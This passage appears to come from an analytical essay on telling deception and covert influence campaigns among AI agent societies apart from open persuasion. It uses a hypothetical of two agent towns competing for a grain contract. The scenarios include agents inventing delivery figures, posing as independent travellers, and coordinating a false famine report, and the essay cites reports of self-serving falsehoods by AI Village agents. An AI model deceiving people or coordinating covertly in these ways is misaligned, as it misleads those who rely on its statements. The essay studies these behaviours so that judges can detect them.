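Harm comes last because a failed campaign is still a campaign, and an honest bid can ruin a competitor. The size of the harm affects how urgently to respond, but not whether the conduct counts as a campaign.

The judge can call something a campaign only if it involved deception that the audience hadn't accepted, or hidden coordination that would have changed how the audience judged the message if they had known about it. Open persuasion with true claims is ordinary competition, even when it does the other side great harm.

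### Two towns and one contract

Suppose two towns of agents, Marl and Fenby, bid to supply a mining camp with grain. The camp is a society of its own, and its members vote on the offers. Marl is cheaper, but Fenby is more reliable, with 95 of its last 100 deliveries on time. Marl tries to win in one of four ways.

*Open boasting.* Six envoys from Marl tour the camp under their own names and tell everyone that no town grows better grain. Marl planned the tour, but the camp knows who sent the envoys and can discount what they say. This is ordinary competition, and it would be even if Fenby lost the contract and had to cut its rations.

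*A lone false claim.* One Marl trader tells a camp member that Fenby delivers late half the time. The true figure is 5%, and the camp has never agreed to accept invented figures. It is harder to tell whether the trader knew the claim was false, and its written reasoning may not help. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes many self-serving falsehoods among the agents of AI Village, but no case where an agent wrote that it intended to lie and then did so.

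The judge therefore questions copies of the trader. If 18 of 20 copies give the correct figure when they have nothing to sell, and most give the false one when a contract is at stake, the trader probably deceived the camp. If the copies give the false figure in both situations, the trader probably misread something. There is no evidence in either case that Marl ran a campaign.

*True stories through disguised speakers.* Marl's council sends five agents to the camp as unconnected travellers, and each accurately describes one of Fenby's late deliveries. Marl searched 100 deliveries for the late ones. If a good supplier is late 5% of the time and a bad one half the time, Marl could easily have found five even if Fenby was a good supplier, so the stories are almost no evidence about Fenby's reliability. But a camp member who takes the travellers for five random customers will think each story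 is ten times as likely to come from a bad supplier's customer. Five independent stories would then multiply the odds that Fenby is a bad supplier by 10⁵, or 100,000.

All five travellers' stories would pass if the judge checked each statement separately. The judge finds the deception only by asking what the camp would conclude about the speakers, and finds the campaign by tracing the five travellers back to the council's order.

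*A coordinated false report of famine.* Marl's council orders ten agents to report, under false names, that Fenby's grain store is nearly empty, when it holds 900 sacks. The agents tell the camp and Fenby's own members, who rush to withdraw grain. Two days later the store holds 100 sacks, and the report looks true. But it was false when the agents first sent it, so this is deception as well as a covert information operation, and it may also destabilise Fenby.

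The table shows how the competing definitions classify the four versions, assuming that the lone trader knew the real figure and that listeners believed everything except the boasts.

| Definition | Open boasting | Lone false claim | True stories, disguised speakers | False famine report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, traditional definition | Only if the envoys disbelieve it | Yes | Not the stories, but the false identities | Yes |
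| Disinformation, by function | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation, by ignorance | Yes, if it makes a truth about Fenby less credible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propaganda, neutral sense | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Propaganda, defective-message sense | No | No | Only if the aim is political | Only if the aim is political |
| Information operation | Yes, if openness is no bar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | No | No | Yes | Yes |

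The definitions differ most on the boasting. Six envoys with a plan to influence the camp meet the literal definition of an information operation, which doesn't require secrecy. The judge can use that label as a description, but needs evidence of concealment or deception before using it as an accusation.

The definitions disagree in a different way about the disguised travellers' stories. Under the Council of Europe report's definitions, the stories are malinformation if Marl meant to harm Fenby, because they are true. Fallis would call them disinformation, because Marl selected and presented them to mislead. Under the defective-message account, whether they are propaganda depends on whether Marl wanted only the contract or also hoped to weaken Fenby's council, although the camp hears the same five stories either way.

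### Which mistake costs more

In judging the boasting, being too severe would do more harm than being too lenient. Banning Marl's envoys would leave the camp with one supplier and no cheaper offer, while letting them boast would do almost no harm. For the lone false claim, the camp can limit the harm from a wrong verdict either way by publishing Fenby's delivery record, which corrects the false belief whether the trader lied or misread a note. The judge needs to determine intent only before punishing the trader.

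Missing the disguised travellers would be a more serious mistake, because the camp might reject its better supplier and Marl would learn that the method works. But a judge that treats every critical stranger as an agent of Marl would silence genuine customers. The full record also helps here, because it shows the 95 deliveries the travellers left out.

The famine report makes both mistakes expensive, and the right amount of evidence depends on the response. Suppose it costs Fenby 1 unit to open its store for inspection, and a false famine report that nobody corrects costs it 50. Inspection is then worthwhile if the chance that the report is false is above 1/50, or 2%. Breaking off relations with Marl is different. Suppose this saves Fenby 40 if Marl was behind the report, but costs it 200 if Marl was innocent. It is worthwhile only if

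probability that Marl is responsible > 200 / (200 + 40) ≈ 83%

The figures are invented, but the gap between them is realistic, because correcting a report usually does less harm than starting a feud. Fenby should open the store at the first rumour and keep trading with Marl until someone finds the council's order or a payment from its treasury. Ten similar messages are not enough to justify retaliating against Marl, because a third town could have written them to start a war.
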